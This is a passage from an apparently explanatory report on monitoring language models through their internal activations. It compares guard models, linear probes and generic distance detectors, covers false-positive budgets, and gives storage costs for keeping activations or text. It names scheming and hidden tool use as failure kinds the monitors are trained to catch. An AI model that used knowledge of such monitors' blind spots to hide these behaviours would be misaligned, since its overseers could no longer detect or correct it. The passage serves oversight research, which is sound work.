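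The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had translated into Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. This fix takes few examples, but it must be repeated for each new kind of harmless traffic. Chen and colleagues' detector needed a similar correction. With 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data as labelled examples, its AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986 on all six models.

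### Targeted, generic and stored summaries

One way to look for unknown problems is to train many targeted probes in the hope that some will also respond to a problem nobody listed. Feng and colleagues tested this by training one guard model on six of the seven kinds of failure and testing it on the seventh. They compared it with the combined detections of six separate guards, each trained on one of those six kinds. Training on the six kinds together helped a lot when the seventh was hidden tool use or scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

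Extra probes use almost no storage, but they use up the false positive budget. Ten independent probes that each flag 1% of harmless conversations together flag 9.6%. A generic distance uses the same budget, and an operator who gives it a large share will catch fewer known harms.

The other approach is to store enough data to answer new questions later. The sizes below use the example from the start, with 40 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, and conversations of 10,000 tokens.

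| What the operator stores | Per conversation | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One distance from normal activity | 2 bytes | 2 MB |
| Ten probe scores | 20 bytes | 20 MB |
| Mean vector of one layer | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| The text | 50 KB | 50 GB |
| Last token's vectors, all layers | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| All tokens, one layer | 82 MB | 82 TB |
| All tokens, all layers | 3.3 GB | 3.3 PB |

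*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a detector that logs 48 numbers per case in less than 1 KB, which makes long-term records practical. Gao found that the activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. Capturing them added no measurable delay for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight, so the difficulty is in storing them.

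A mean vector is a reasonable compromise because a developer can train new linear probes on it, but it dilutes brief signals in long conversations. Storing the text is usually a better use of storage. An operator who keeps the model and the exact tokens of its complete input can recompute all 3.3 GB of activations from 50 KB of tokens, apart from small rounding differences.

Guan and colleagues note that recomputing activations from saved text requires another full pass through the model, which removes much of a probe's efficiency advantage. Their formula of two operations per parameter per token gives about 160 trillion operations for one pass over 10,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who expects to try many probes on the same conversations can recompute the activations once and save them. The experiments in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring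 Across Language Models* reused saved activations in this way, and loading them from disk was then the main overhead in preparing inputs for new probes. An operator who keeps text also keeps any private information users typed, and has to retain old versions of the model because a new version would compute different activations.

Stored data lets the developer label some examples of a new problem after someone discovers it, train a probe on them and search past conversations for more. It cannot prevent the first instance. A generic distance can help people discover the problem sooner by picking out unusual conversations for them to read. An operator with a million stored conversations and enough staff to review 1,000 could have them read the 500 most unusual and 500 picked at random, because some problems will not look unusual by any distance.
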